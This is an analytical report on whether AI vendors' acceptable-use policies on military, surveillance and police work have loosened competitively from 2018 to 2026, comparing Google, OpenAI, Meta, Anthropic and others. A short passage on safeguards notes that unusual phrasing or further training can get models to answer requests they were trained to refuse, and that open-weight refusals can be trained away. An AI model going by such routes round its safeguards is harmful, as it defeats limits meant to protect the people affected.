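# Are AI vendors' acceptable-use policies subject to a race to the bottom?

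## What acceptable-use policies are and what a race to the bottom would look like

An acceptable-use policy is a binding list of the uses that an AI vendor forbids. Vendors such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta attach one to their foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model can summarise a school textbook or sort intelligence reports, so a vendor cannot prevent unwanted uses through product design alone and needs written rules. These usually appear in the terms of service or, for a model that people download, in the licence. Internet platforms have long had similar policies, and some public libraries have rules that forbid patrons to 3D-print guns.

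Since 2018 several AI vendors have loosened their written policies on military, surveillance and police work. One explanation is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards to win business until all of them have weaker standards than they would have chosen together. Another is that a single customer, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025), buys enough to press each vendor for the terms it wants.

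### Five layers of restriction

Vendors can restrict use in four places besides the published policy, and those four differ in who controls them and who can inspect them.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The vendor alone | Anyone |
| Written exception for approved customers | The vendor, usually at a customer's request | Vendor and customer; the public sees what the vendor chooses to describe |
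| Individual contract | Vendor and customer together | The two parties, unless one of them publishes it |
| The model's trained refusals | The vendor, by retraining the model or changing its filters | Nobody can read them like a text, but anyone with access can probe them |
| Monitoring and suspension | The vendor | The vendor; a user learns of a warning or a ban |

AI vendors often change their published policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) end with a changelog of fourteen entries, from February 2021 to October 2026. Anthropic rewrites its policy about once a year, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the latest changes to new model capabilities, customer feedback and misuse the company had observed. A vendor's own summary of an edit can omit an important change, which readers can then find only by comparing the two versions. For example, OpenAI's changelog describes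 the January 2024 edit as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) notes that OpenAI reportedly deleted a line against "military and warfare" uses that same month, which the changelog does not mention.

An exception lifts part of a published policy for particular customers without changing the text. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, lets the company sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions" to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI forbids national security, police and intelligence uses without its review and approval, and grants case-by-case exceptions to other rules. Outsiders learn what an exception contains only if the vendor discloses it or someone leaks it. Anthropic's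 *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. Axios's *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025) cited an unnamed source who said that Anthropic would let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with its government models, with a human in the loop.

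A contract can lift a ban in the general policy or add limits that the policy lacks. OpenAI announced three such limits in *Our agreement with the Department of War*: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Most contracts stay private, however, and Klyman notes that a weapons manufacturer might therefore negotiate permission that the published policy appears to deny, while regulators and the public still believe the published version. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) makes the stronger claim that companies and officials now settle the most consequential questions about AI use in contract negotiations, outside legislatures and international forums.

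Vendors also train their models to refuse some requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Klyman reports that many developers say they use this method to reduce outputs that would break their policies, and that some add classifiers, separate filters that screen requests or answers. Refusals match the written rules only roughly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* warns users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and the company lets people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. Models also sometimes answer requests they were trained to refuse, and Klyman cites studies in which unusual phrasing or further training had this effect. Outsiders can test public models for such errors, but not the custom models that Anthropic builds for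 national security customers, which its chief executive Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described as the first of their kind.

Finally, a vendor can monitor for violations and cut off users who commit them. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, throttle, suspend or terminate a user. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that originated in Russia and promoted a fake think tank (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Monitoring works only where the vendor can see how its model is used. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* of July 2026, OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive government settings. Enforcement there has to rely more on the contract, the model's refusals and the customer's own overseers.

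Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, lose most of this structure. Users can train the refusals away and the developer has no traffic to monitor, so the licence is almost the only control left. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists several licences' restrictions and the consequences of violating them. For example, Meta can terminate the licence for its Llama 4 model, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek restricts military use. Neither company can easily detect violations. Klyman still expects companies using these models to mostly comply, because their lawyers dislike the risk.

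### What vendors forbade in 2024

Klyman surveyed the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Of the 30, 19 were based in the United States and 12 had released the weights of their main models. For each developer, Klyman looked first in the terms of service, then in the main model's licence, then in any binding document that either referred to. Klyman then read the policies line by line and listed every distinct prohibited use, which gave 127 categories. In a second pass, Klyman marked each policy 1 for every category it explicitly named and 0 for every category it did not.

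Misinformation and harassment were the most common bans, appearing in 26 policies each, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and child sexual abuse material, with 21 each. Far fewer policies had bans in more contested areas, with 9 restricting political content, 8 medical advice, 7 weapons and 7 surveillance. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI restricted weapons. Klyman names five developers that restricted surveillance, and their wording varied a good deal. Google forbade "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", while AI2 singled out "military surveillance".

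These figures are a limited guide to which military and police uses were allowed. A weapons ban does not cover everything an army does, and an army could have used several of the seven vendors' models for logistics without breaking the weapons clause. Klyman gives no separate count for police use. A zero in the grid does not mean that the vendor allowed the use, since all 30 policies banned illegal content in general terms. A long list of bans does not make a policy strict, either. Anthropic had 69 prohibited categories and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had 6, but Klyman suggests that developers of open-weight models may list more bans partly because they lose little by listing bans they cannot enforce. The survey also leaves out developers that had no policy for a model, such as xAI, which had released Grok-1 without use restrictions.

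*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), a later and smaller comparison, found a similar split among the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, collected in November 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI prohibited weapons development, and only those two had extensive clauses on surveillance and criminal justice. Google had a single clause on tracking people without consent. The DeepSeek terms in the comparison had no weapons clause, but the licence for its downloadable models restricts military use, so the findings depend partly on which documents are compared.

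How vendors enforced their policies was mostly unknown in 2024. In an April blog post also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman reported that 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies and 2 gave users any justification when they did. In a second round of the same transparency exercise in 2024, 10 of 14 developers disclosed some high-level detail about enforcement, and 8 disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman inferred that some policies may be public relations, since a company can publish a strict policy without spending anything to enforce it.

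Disclosure has since improved, but unevenly. OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging the number, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a case in which OpenAI disrupted misuse of its models for surveillance, and adds that little is known about whether the company's classifiers caught it. The evidence on whether vendors have lowered their standards in practice therefore comes mainly from the text of their policies.

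### Four claims inside one phrase

"Race to the bottom" bundles together four claims, and each can be true without the next.

1. Loosening: vendors' rules permit more than they used to.
2. Convergence: the rules of different vendors grow more alike, at the permissive end.
3. Cause: vendors loosen because they expect to lose business to rivals with looser rules.
4. Harm: the result is worse than the vendors, or the public, would choose if the vendors could act together.

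Comparing dated versions of the same document shows whether its terms have loosened, as long as the versions are comparable. A vendor might tighten its published policy in the same month that it signs a broad exception, and a count of published clauses would then show tightening even though the vendor had loosened its restrictions overall.

Klyman's measure of convergence between policies can mislead. For each pair of developers, Klyman computed the share of 127 categories on which their policies agreed, counting a category as agreement if both policies named it or both left it out. Two short lists therefore score high almost automatically. The US company Together prohibited 7 categories and the Technology Innovation Institute prohibited 6, so they could disagree on at most 13, and their score could not fall below about 0.9 even if they had no ban in common. A race to the bottom in which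 every vendor deleted most of its policy would therefore raise the scores sharply, so anyone interpreting a rise has to check which clauses the vendors still share.

It is harder to establish whether competition caused a policy change, that is, whether the vendor would have made the same change without rivals. Klyman plausibly suggests that a customer's cautious lawyers may recommend a rival's model that comes without restrictions, which gives a developer that wants the widest uptake a reason to drop its own. This is a conjecture about motive that the survey did not test. Evidence would have to come from the timing of the change, lost or threatened contracts, or what executives said when they made it.

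In an invented case, three vendors all forbid police forces to use their models to transcribe interviews with suspects, because the models mishear too many words. Over two years the models improve. Each vendor runs its own accuracy tests, finds that errors are rare, and lifts the ban on condition that an officer checks the transcript. No police force had threatened to leave, and no vendor knew what the others were planning. The rules have loosened and now match almost word for word, but this is not a race to the bottom because competition didn't cause the change. A monopolist with the same test results would have done the same thing. Something similar may occur in reality, since the source who spoke to Axios attributed Anthropic's planned expansion to improvements in capability and reliability across the industry.

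A single large buyer makes the cause even harder to identify. If a ministry demands the same clause from every vendor and gets it, the pressure comes from the customer. But the demand has force partly because the ministry can go to another vendor, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it fell out with Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. Rivalry and buying power can shape the same contract, and a formal model of vendor rivalry offers a way to determine how much each contributes.

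Whether a race to the bottom does harm depends on how the resulting rules compare with those vendors would have set together. OpenAI's public statements hint at what those would be. OpenAI described its three limits as ones that several other leading laboratories generally share, and its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) backs legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what a company would accept if it were binding. Vendors and the public may also want different things. Klyman argues that developers choose their bans largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks, and rules that suited all the vendors could still be bad for everyone else.

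### Whether looser means worse

The word "bottom" implies that the stricter rule was better, which is not always true. Klyman gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 policy, which banned uses related to operating heavy machinery that risked death or injury, and could plausibly have covered a robotics company turning spoken instructions into robot commands. A flat ban on intelligence work would likewise stop an analyst from using a model to trace human traffickers, one of the purposes for which Anthropic wrote its 2024 exceptions. If an old clause blocked lawful police or defence work that most people would support, dropping it is an improvement, even if competition prompted the change.

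OpenAI takes the argument further in its national security principles, contending that democracies should not go without powerful AI while their adversaries use it freely, and that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to their publics. On that view, a vendor that refuses a lawful use substitutes its own judgement for the voters'. Klyman, who is much more critical of the vendors, shares part of the premise, arguing that no democratic process chose technology companies to decide what counts as acceptable use.

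This is a serious objection, and counting deleted clauses does not answer it. But it depends on the law imposing the limits that the vendor's rule used to impose. If a statute or court already limits surveillance of residents, a vendor that withdraws its own ban removes a duplicate. Withdrawing the ban removes the only limit when the law does not cover the use, or was written before software could read millions of messages in an afternoon. OpenAI acknowledges in the same principles that legal and oversight frameworks are sometimes underdeveloped and may need to change before deployment is appropriate. Whether a looser rule counts as a lower one therefore has to be argued for each use, by reading the policy alongside the relevant law.

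## How published rules on military use changed, 2018 to 2026

AI vendors' published rules on military use changed in different ways between 2018 and 2026. Google and OpenAI deleted bans. Meta kept its ban but exempted friendly governments. Anthropic also exempted selected government agencies, and later wrote a longer weapons clause for everyone else.

### Google

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied software for it, and after the contract became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter of protest. Google did not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published its AI Principles. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the US privacy group EPIC, traces the principles to the outcry over Maven.

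Google's 2018 AI principles listed four "Applications we will not pursue". *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) gives these as weapons, surveillance, technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm", and uses that contravene international law and human rights. According to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025), the weapons entry covered only weapons designed to hurt people, and the surveillance entry covered only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. A tool like Maven's fell between the prohibited and permitted uses, since the software found objects and people decided what to do about them.

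Unlike an acceptable-use policy, the AI Principles also bound Google's own conduct, and no customer had to agree to them. Google had separate rules for users of its generative models, and it was not among the seven developers whose policies named weapons in Klyman's 2024 survey. In 2024, the Principles therefore barred Google from building software for a rifle, but a customer who used Gemini to help design one would have broken no clause that mentioned weapons.

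Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Tiku and De Vynck found all four entries in a copy that the Internet Archive had saved on 30 January. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google commits itself to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The new text keeps international law as a general aim but drops the two named uses. Most of the weapons that armies buy are lawful, so Google could now help to build a missile's guidance system, which the 2018 list ruled out, and still keep to its principles.

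Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They cited a "global competition" for "AI leadership" and argued that the technology had evolved since 2018 (Fortune, 2025). A separate Fortune (2025) article quotes their view that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that like-minded companies and governments should work together. Their argument concerns rivalry between countries and does not mention rival vendors or lost contracts. The same article notes that the new principles appeared a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to the blog post, which did not mention the old promises.

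### OpenAI

OpenAI's early rule was broader than Google's, and customers had to accept it as part of the company's policy. Until 10 January 2024 OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) observes that, taken literally, this excluded any official use by an army. Practice was already looser than the text. In 2023, as Pentagon interest grew, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some custom chatbots hosted by OpenAI suggested that US military staff were using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork.

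In January 2024 OpenAI removed the phrase "military and warfare" from its usage policy without announcing the deletion. The policy instead told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that ordinary users could remember, now that they could build their own versions of ChatGPT. In a later email, he wrote that OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to give "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

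Felix would not tell The Intercept whether the new ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told the outlet that narrowing the rule to weapons left OpenAI free to support other parts of military operations. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new version put legality ahead of safety, since much warfare and weapons development is lawful. Khlaaf and OpenAI researchers had warned of the risks of military use in a 2022 paper, so the company knew about them.

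OpenAI later made the text more specific. The version that took effect on 29 October 2025 banned "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). It also banned "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, keeps the weapons clause word for word, extends the approval requirement to law enforcement, and adds a section on case-by-case exceptions.

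Suppose an army wants a summary of its purchase orders, an analysis of intercepted foreign messages and code for a gun's fire control. OpenAI's rule in force until January 2024 prohibited all three. Its replacement clearly prohibited only the fire-control code. The October 2025 text still prohibited the code and required OpenAI's approval for the analysis, and possibly for the summary, depending on how broadly one reads "national security". The November 2026 text keeps these restrictions but makes it clear that OpenAI might make exceptions. OpenAI's published rule is therefore looser than it was in 2023 but stricter than it was in early 2024.

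OpenAI's fullest statement of what it will approve is its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026. The principles do not rule out offensive military operations. OpenAI argues that a line between offence and defence does not work because the same capability can serve either, depending on purpose and context. The principles do not rule out targeting either, but OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate large parts of the process. It refuses to support systems that choose and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by people.

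That refusal is narrower than it may look, because OpenAI adds that appropriate judgement does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". People need only decide the conditions of deployment, including the type of target, the area and the duration. A drone that a commander sends to attack any armoured vehicle within a given valley for two hours could meet this test, even though nobody approves each strike and most people would call it a fully autonomous weapon. The principles are close to DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI attributed its new approach to "changes in AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment".

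### Meta

Meta's licence for Llama 2, a downloadable model released in July 2023, included an acceptable-use policy that prohibited military and warfare applications and espionage. The licences for later Llama models repeated the prohibition. Like OpenAI's rule of the same period, it covered any military use, with or without weapons.

On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US government agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use Llama for defence and national security. Meta made the same exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 extended access to more allies in Europe and Asia. Clegg argued that China and other countries were investing heavily in their own open models, and that the United States and its allies would be safer and richer if American open models became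 the world standard.

The timing suggests that Meta was also responding to a Reuters report, published a few days before Clegg's announcement, that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a military intelligence tool on an older Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could do little about the breach. The ban had mainly kept out organisations that obey licences, such as American defence contractors, and the exception allowed them to use Llama.

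In its approval process, OpenAI reviews the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, while Meta's exception depends mostly on which country the user serves. If a French army office and a Chinese one used the same model for the same job under the same licence, only the Chinese office would be in breach. This makes Meta's rule simple to describe, but the wording of the general ban doesn't show what the governments covered by the exception may do.

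### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy of 6 June 2024 had no general ban on military customers. It forbade users to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons" or other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". A separate clause on tracking people without their consent also forbade "battlefield management applications".

The same policy already contained, word for word, the clause on tailored government contracts that is still in force. Anthropic first described how it was using the clause when it offered two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud marketplace. The permitted uses included "providing warning in advance of potential military activities", which Anthropic presented as giving diplomacy a chance to prevent them. The company limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a fairly low level of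 danger on its own scale, though it said this limit applied "at present". It explained that it was adapting its terms to governments' "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities".

Anthropic's weapons rule for the general public grew from one entry in the 2024 policy to six in the policy in force since 12 November 2026. Anthropic now bans arming drones and other unmanned vehicles, testing weapons, and software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". Two of the entries specify biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The ban on battlefield management remains among the rules on tracking people.

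The policy became looser on one point. The 2024 clause covered anyone who marketed or distributed weapons, but the current one covers sales and transfers only if they are illegal or evade controls such as export licences. A licensed gun shop that asks Claude to write its catalogue is now less likely to violate the policy.

Anthropic explains the 2026 rewrite mainly as clarification, informed by patterns of misuse in weapons development that it had seen over the previous year. The ban on weapons development is older than the rewrite. *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), from ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' terms, records a universal prohibition in a copy captured on 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon broke with the company. The 2025 update had focused on attacks against computers and networks, adding a section on them because Anthropic's models had become better at acting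 on their own.

Despite this tightening, outsiders cannot tell from the public policy what a defence ministry may do with Claude, because a tailored contract can set aside any of the new entries and the policy lists no limits that every such contract must keep. Anthropic was also more flexible in talks than the flat ban suggests. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that the company did not reject autonomous weapons in principle, but considered its models not yet reliable enough for them and offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable.

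### Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI

Amazon was among the seven developers whose policies named weapons in 2024. Its responsible AI policy forbids customers from using its AI services for a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. This limits how a weapon works but doesn't restrict other military uses. Amazon never had a general ban on military use.

In October 2018, four months after Google published its principles, Microsoft's president Brad Smith wrote that the company would sell its technology to the US military and take part in the debate about its ethics from inside. He was responding publicly to employees who wanted Microsoft to drop out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Microsoft's stance also matters for OpenAI's rules because Microsoft, a major defence contractor, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Two of the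 critics whom The Intercept interviewed in 2024 pointed to that partnership. Resale also involves contracts that outsiders cannot read. Klyman notes that developers' contracts with cloud providers often have their own use restrictions, and that it is unclear how far these alter the developer's public policy.

Mistral, the French developer, also had a weapons clause in April 2024. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence AI company, to build military systems. This work is compatible with the clause if the clause applies only to Mistral's users, just as Google's promise about its own conduct did not apply to its customers. It is unclear whether the clause has become looser since 2024.

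xAI had no military limit that it could give up to win a contract. Grok-1 came without use restrictions in March 2024, and the company's terms still had no weapons ban when Davidson and colleagues collected them the next year.

### Vague by design?

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, often gave feedback on military-use rules, and left the company in June 2025. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she argues that the leading companies have no coherent policy on military use, and that comparing texts in this way credits them with more meaning than they have. She says the companies' public descriptions are "vague by design" to preserve "optionality" for the people in charge.

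Shoker's main example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms in early 2026 in which, according to Bloomberg, participants used OpenAI's open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that any such use would have to comply with the company's usage policy, which at the time banned the development and use of weapons. The model's reported job was to turn spoken orders into digital instructions. The trial broke the policy if a component of a weapon system counts as part of the weapon, but complied if the speech tool is judged on its own. OpenAI did not specify which reading it used, and both are reasonable.

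Shoker has similar doubts about OpenAI's promise, in its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, that nobody would use its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons. A model could be part of such a weapon without directing it. She compares the promise with Google's 2018 defence of Project Maven, in which the company called its object-detection software "non-offensive", and advises readers to be wary whenever a company claims its products have no "offensive" or "kinetic" use.

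Shoker's claim that the vagueness is deliberate is an informed inference. Shoker writes that the post draws only on public reporting, so it does not document anyone at OpenAI deciding to be vague. The claim fits the January 2024 episode well, since OpenAI replaced a plain phrase with a broad one and its spokesperson then declined to define it. It also fits the principles that Google adopted in 2025. It fits Anthropic's current weapons clause poorly, because "targeting, fire control, or engagement" is very specific. Anthropic's flexibility comes from the clause that allows tailored contracts.

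Companies have partly answered Shoker's complaint, though not in direct reply. In 2024, Felix defended rules such as "Don't harm others" as "broad yet easily grasped and relevant in numerous contexts". OpenAI went further in its principles of July 2026, where it abandons the distinction between offence and defence that Shoker distrusts and admits that it may support targeting. It also compares its future decisions to a common-law system, in which individual cases gradually make general principles clearer. It promises to share those precedents with its own staff, within legal and security limits, but makes no such promise to outsiders. Shoker had asked companies to be more forthright with both groups.

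### Did the rules converge?

The table lists the main changes. "Looser" and "tighter" describe the published text or the announced exception, not what any customer did with a model.

| Company | Date | Old rule | New rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (AI Principles) | February 2025 | Would not pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law | Looser |
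| Google (rules for users) | April 2024 to November 2025 | No clause naming weapons | No ban on weapons development | Unchanged; no limit to loosen |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No "military and warfare" use, no weapons development | No harm to others, including developing or using weapons | Looser |
| OpenAI | By October 2025 | As above | Names conventional weapons and procurement; national security use needs approval | Tighter |
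| OpenAI | November 2026 | As above | Same weapons clause; approval also needed for law enforcement; published route to exceptions | Unclear |
| Meta (Llama) | November 2024 | No military or warfare use | Same ban, with an exception for US agencies and contractors, later for allies | Looser |
| Anthropic | 2024 | No weapons design, no battlefield management | Same bans, with foreign intelligence analysis allowed for selected agencies | Looser |
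| Anthropic | November 2026 | One entry on weapons | Six entries, including targeting, fire control and armed drones | Tighter |
| Amazon | 2024 onwards | No lethal function in a weapon without human control | No known change | Unclear |
| Microsoft | 2018 onwards | No general military limit | None | Unchanged; no limit to loosen |
| Mistral | 2024 onwards | Weapons clause | No known change | Unclear |
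| xAI | March 2024 to November 2025 | No use restrictions on Grok-1 | Terms without a ban on weapons development | No limit to loosen |

The rules on who may buy did converge at the permissive end. In 2023, OpenAI's and Meta's policies, as written, excluded every military. None of the eight companies now has a published rule that would exclude the Pentagon altogether.

The vendors' wording did not converge. In the comparison by Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI still had explicit weapons bans, while Google and xAI did not. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved further from the other two by adding detail to their weapons rules, which would not be expected in a simple race to delete restrictions.

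Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI now all keep a strict rule for the general public and lift parts of it for governments they select. The public rule can grow stricter year after year without hurting defence sales, because the customers who would object no longer have to follow it.

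## How published rules on surveillance and police use changed, 2020 to 2026

Within four days in June 2020, three large technology companies stopped offering facial recognition to US police. This is the clearest case of AI companies tightening their rules at the same time. Rules for general-purpose models came later, and vendors have since loosened some and tightened others.

### Facial recognition in June 2020

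Facial recognition software compares the face in one image with a stored collection of faces. Sheriff's deputies in Washington County, Oregon, used Amazon's Rekognition to compare a man caught on a surveillance camera with past mug shots, according to Courthouse News (2020). Civil rights groups and some Amazon employees had long objected to selling such software to police, partly because it seemed to make more mistakes with women and people of colour. The protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 gave these objections far more weight.

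IBM acted first, announcing in a letter to Congress that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (IBM, 2020). The withdrawal had no end date and applied to every kind of customer. IBM would continue to support clients who already used the software, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* (2020).

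Amazon's pause, announced on 10 June, was shorter and narrower. It barred police from using Rekognition for one year (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). Amazon hoped that Congress would use the time to write rules. Organisations that search for missing or sexually exploited children kept their access (DW, 2020, *Amazon bans police use of facial recognition tech*). Amazon did not answer when reporters asked whether the pause covered federal agencies.

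Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, followed on 11 June by promising not to sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). He acknowledged that no US police departments were customers for the software (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*). Microsoft therefore gave up possible future sales, while Amazon turned away police forces already using its product. Google had nothing to withdraw because it had decided in 2018 not to offer general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud.

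In a December 2018 blog post, Smith had already called for legislation on facial recognition because he feared "a commercial race to the bottom" in which companies had to choose between social responsibility and market success. In June 2020 he added that the three withdrawals would be less effective if other companies did not follow, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* (2020). Several did not, including Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs copied off the web and continued to sell to police.

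The three promises have not held up equally well. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, which the ACLU of Washington (2021) welcomed, but the pause covered less than the headlines suggested. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project to search images with Rekognition for items such as weapons. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the moratorium, which applied only to face comparison by police in criminal investigations. Congress has not passed the law Microsoft asked for, so by its own terms, Microsoft's pledge still applies.

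IBM's promise has a bigger gap. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a system that would let police and immigration officers match photographs of faces. IBM argued that the contract was consistent with its 2020 letter because the system was not general purpose and could not pick faces out of a crowd. The letter's wording supports IBM, but many people who read it in 2020 would not have expected the company to build a face-matching system for a national police database three years later.

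### Facial recognition with general-purpose models

General-purpose models that accept images raised the question again, because customers could now try to identify faces without buying a special product. In May 2024, Microsoft revised the terms of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sold OpenAI's models to businesses, to ban facial recognition "by or for" a US police department. It also banned police anywhere in the world from using the service for live facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras. The first version of the change appeared to ban US police from using the service at all, which Microsoft told TechCrunch was an error.

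Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that an earlier version had already prohibited all users, including US police, from identifying people by their faces, although news coverage presented the revision as a new restriction. On that account, Microsoft replaced a general ban with a more explicit ban on the users who worried people most. The change gave US police no new freedom, but it may have given some to a bank that wanted to check customers' faces. The rest of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* still forbade uses that break the law or violate other people's rights.

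The revision also left most police work unaffected. In April 2024 Axon, which makes body cameras, launched a tool that used an OpenAI model to draft police reports from recorded audio. The tool did not identify people by face, so the new limit did not apply to it.

OpenAI's rules became narrower and more specific. From January 2024, OpenAI forbade developers to use biometric systems, including facial recognition, for identification or assessment. In October 2025 it replaced this rule with bans on "facial recognition databases without data subject consent" and on real-time remote identification in public spaces. An airport gate that matches consenting travellers to their passport photos would have broken the old rule but complies with the new ones. A detective who compares a suspect's photo with a file of mug shots would probably break the new rules too, because the people in the file never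 consented.

OpenAI's new wording closely resembles the EU's AI Act but leaves out the Act's exceptions for police, so its published policy is stricter than the Act on this point. The exceptions cover targeted searches for missing people and imminent threats to life, according to OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*.

Anthropic has listed facial recognition as a prohibited use since at least September 2023. Its guidance on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, extends the ban to using other people's tools. Under this guidance, an agent may not "use facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites". Without that rule, a customer could have told Claude to run photographs through another company's search page instead of analyzing them itself.

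### Predicting crimes and deciding cases

Until January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "High risk government decision-making", with policing, criminal justice, migration and asylum as examples. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes how that month's revision sorted the rules into three lists, for all users, for developers and for people who build custom chatbots. OpenAI then prohibited only high-stakes *automated* decisions in these fields, so an officer could consult a model about a case as long as the officer made the decision. This loosened the policy but attracted much less attention than the deletion of "military and warfare" on the same day.

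Later versions restored part of the rule. By autumn 2025, OpenAI prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and named law enforcement and migration among those areas. In November 2026 it widened "decisions" to "actions", which also covers transactions and submissions. The policy now also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". The word "solely" could allow a score that also uses a person's criminal record.

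Anthropic moved further toward strict rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned predictive policing and decisions about parole or sentencing, and the 2024 and 2025 versions kept both bans. The version in force since November 2026 forbids using its products to "make or suggest" decisions anywhere in a law enforcement or criminal justice process, including whether to investigate, charge, arrest or prosecute. Under this version, review by a qualified person, Anthropic's usual safeguard for risky decisions, does not make these uses acceptable.

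Suppose a police chief wants a model to forecast which streets will have burglaries next week, rank parolees by their risk of reoffending, and recommend whether to open an investigation into a named man. OpenAI's current policy would require the company's approval for all three because they are police work. It has no specific clause against the street forecast, might allow the ranking if it draws on past offences, and would allow the recommendation if a person reviewed it. Anthropic's policy prohibits the ranking if it informs decisions about release, and prohibits the recommendation outright. The policy is less clear on the street forecast, because it names predictive policing as an example of tracking a person but also permits aggregated analysis that does not serve a prohibited purpose.

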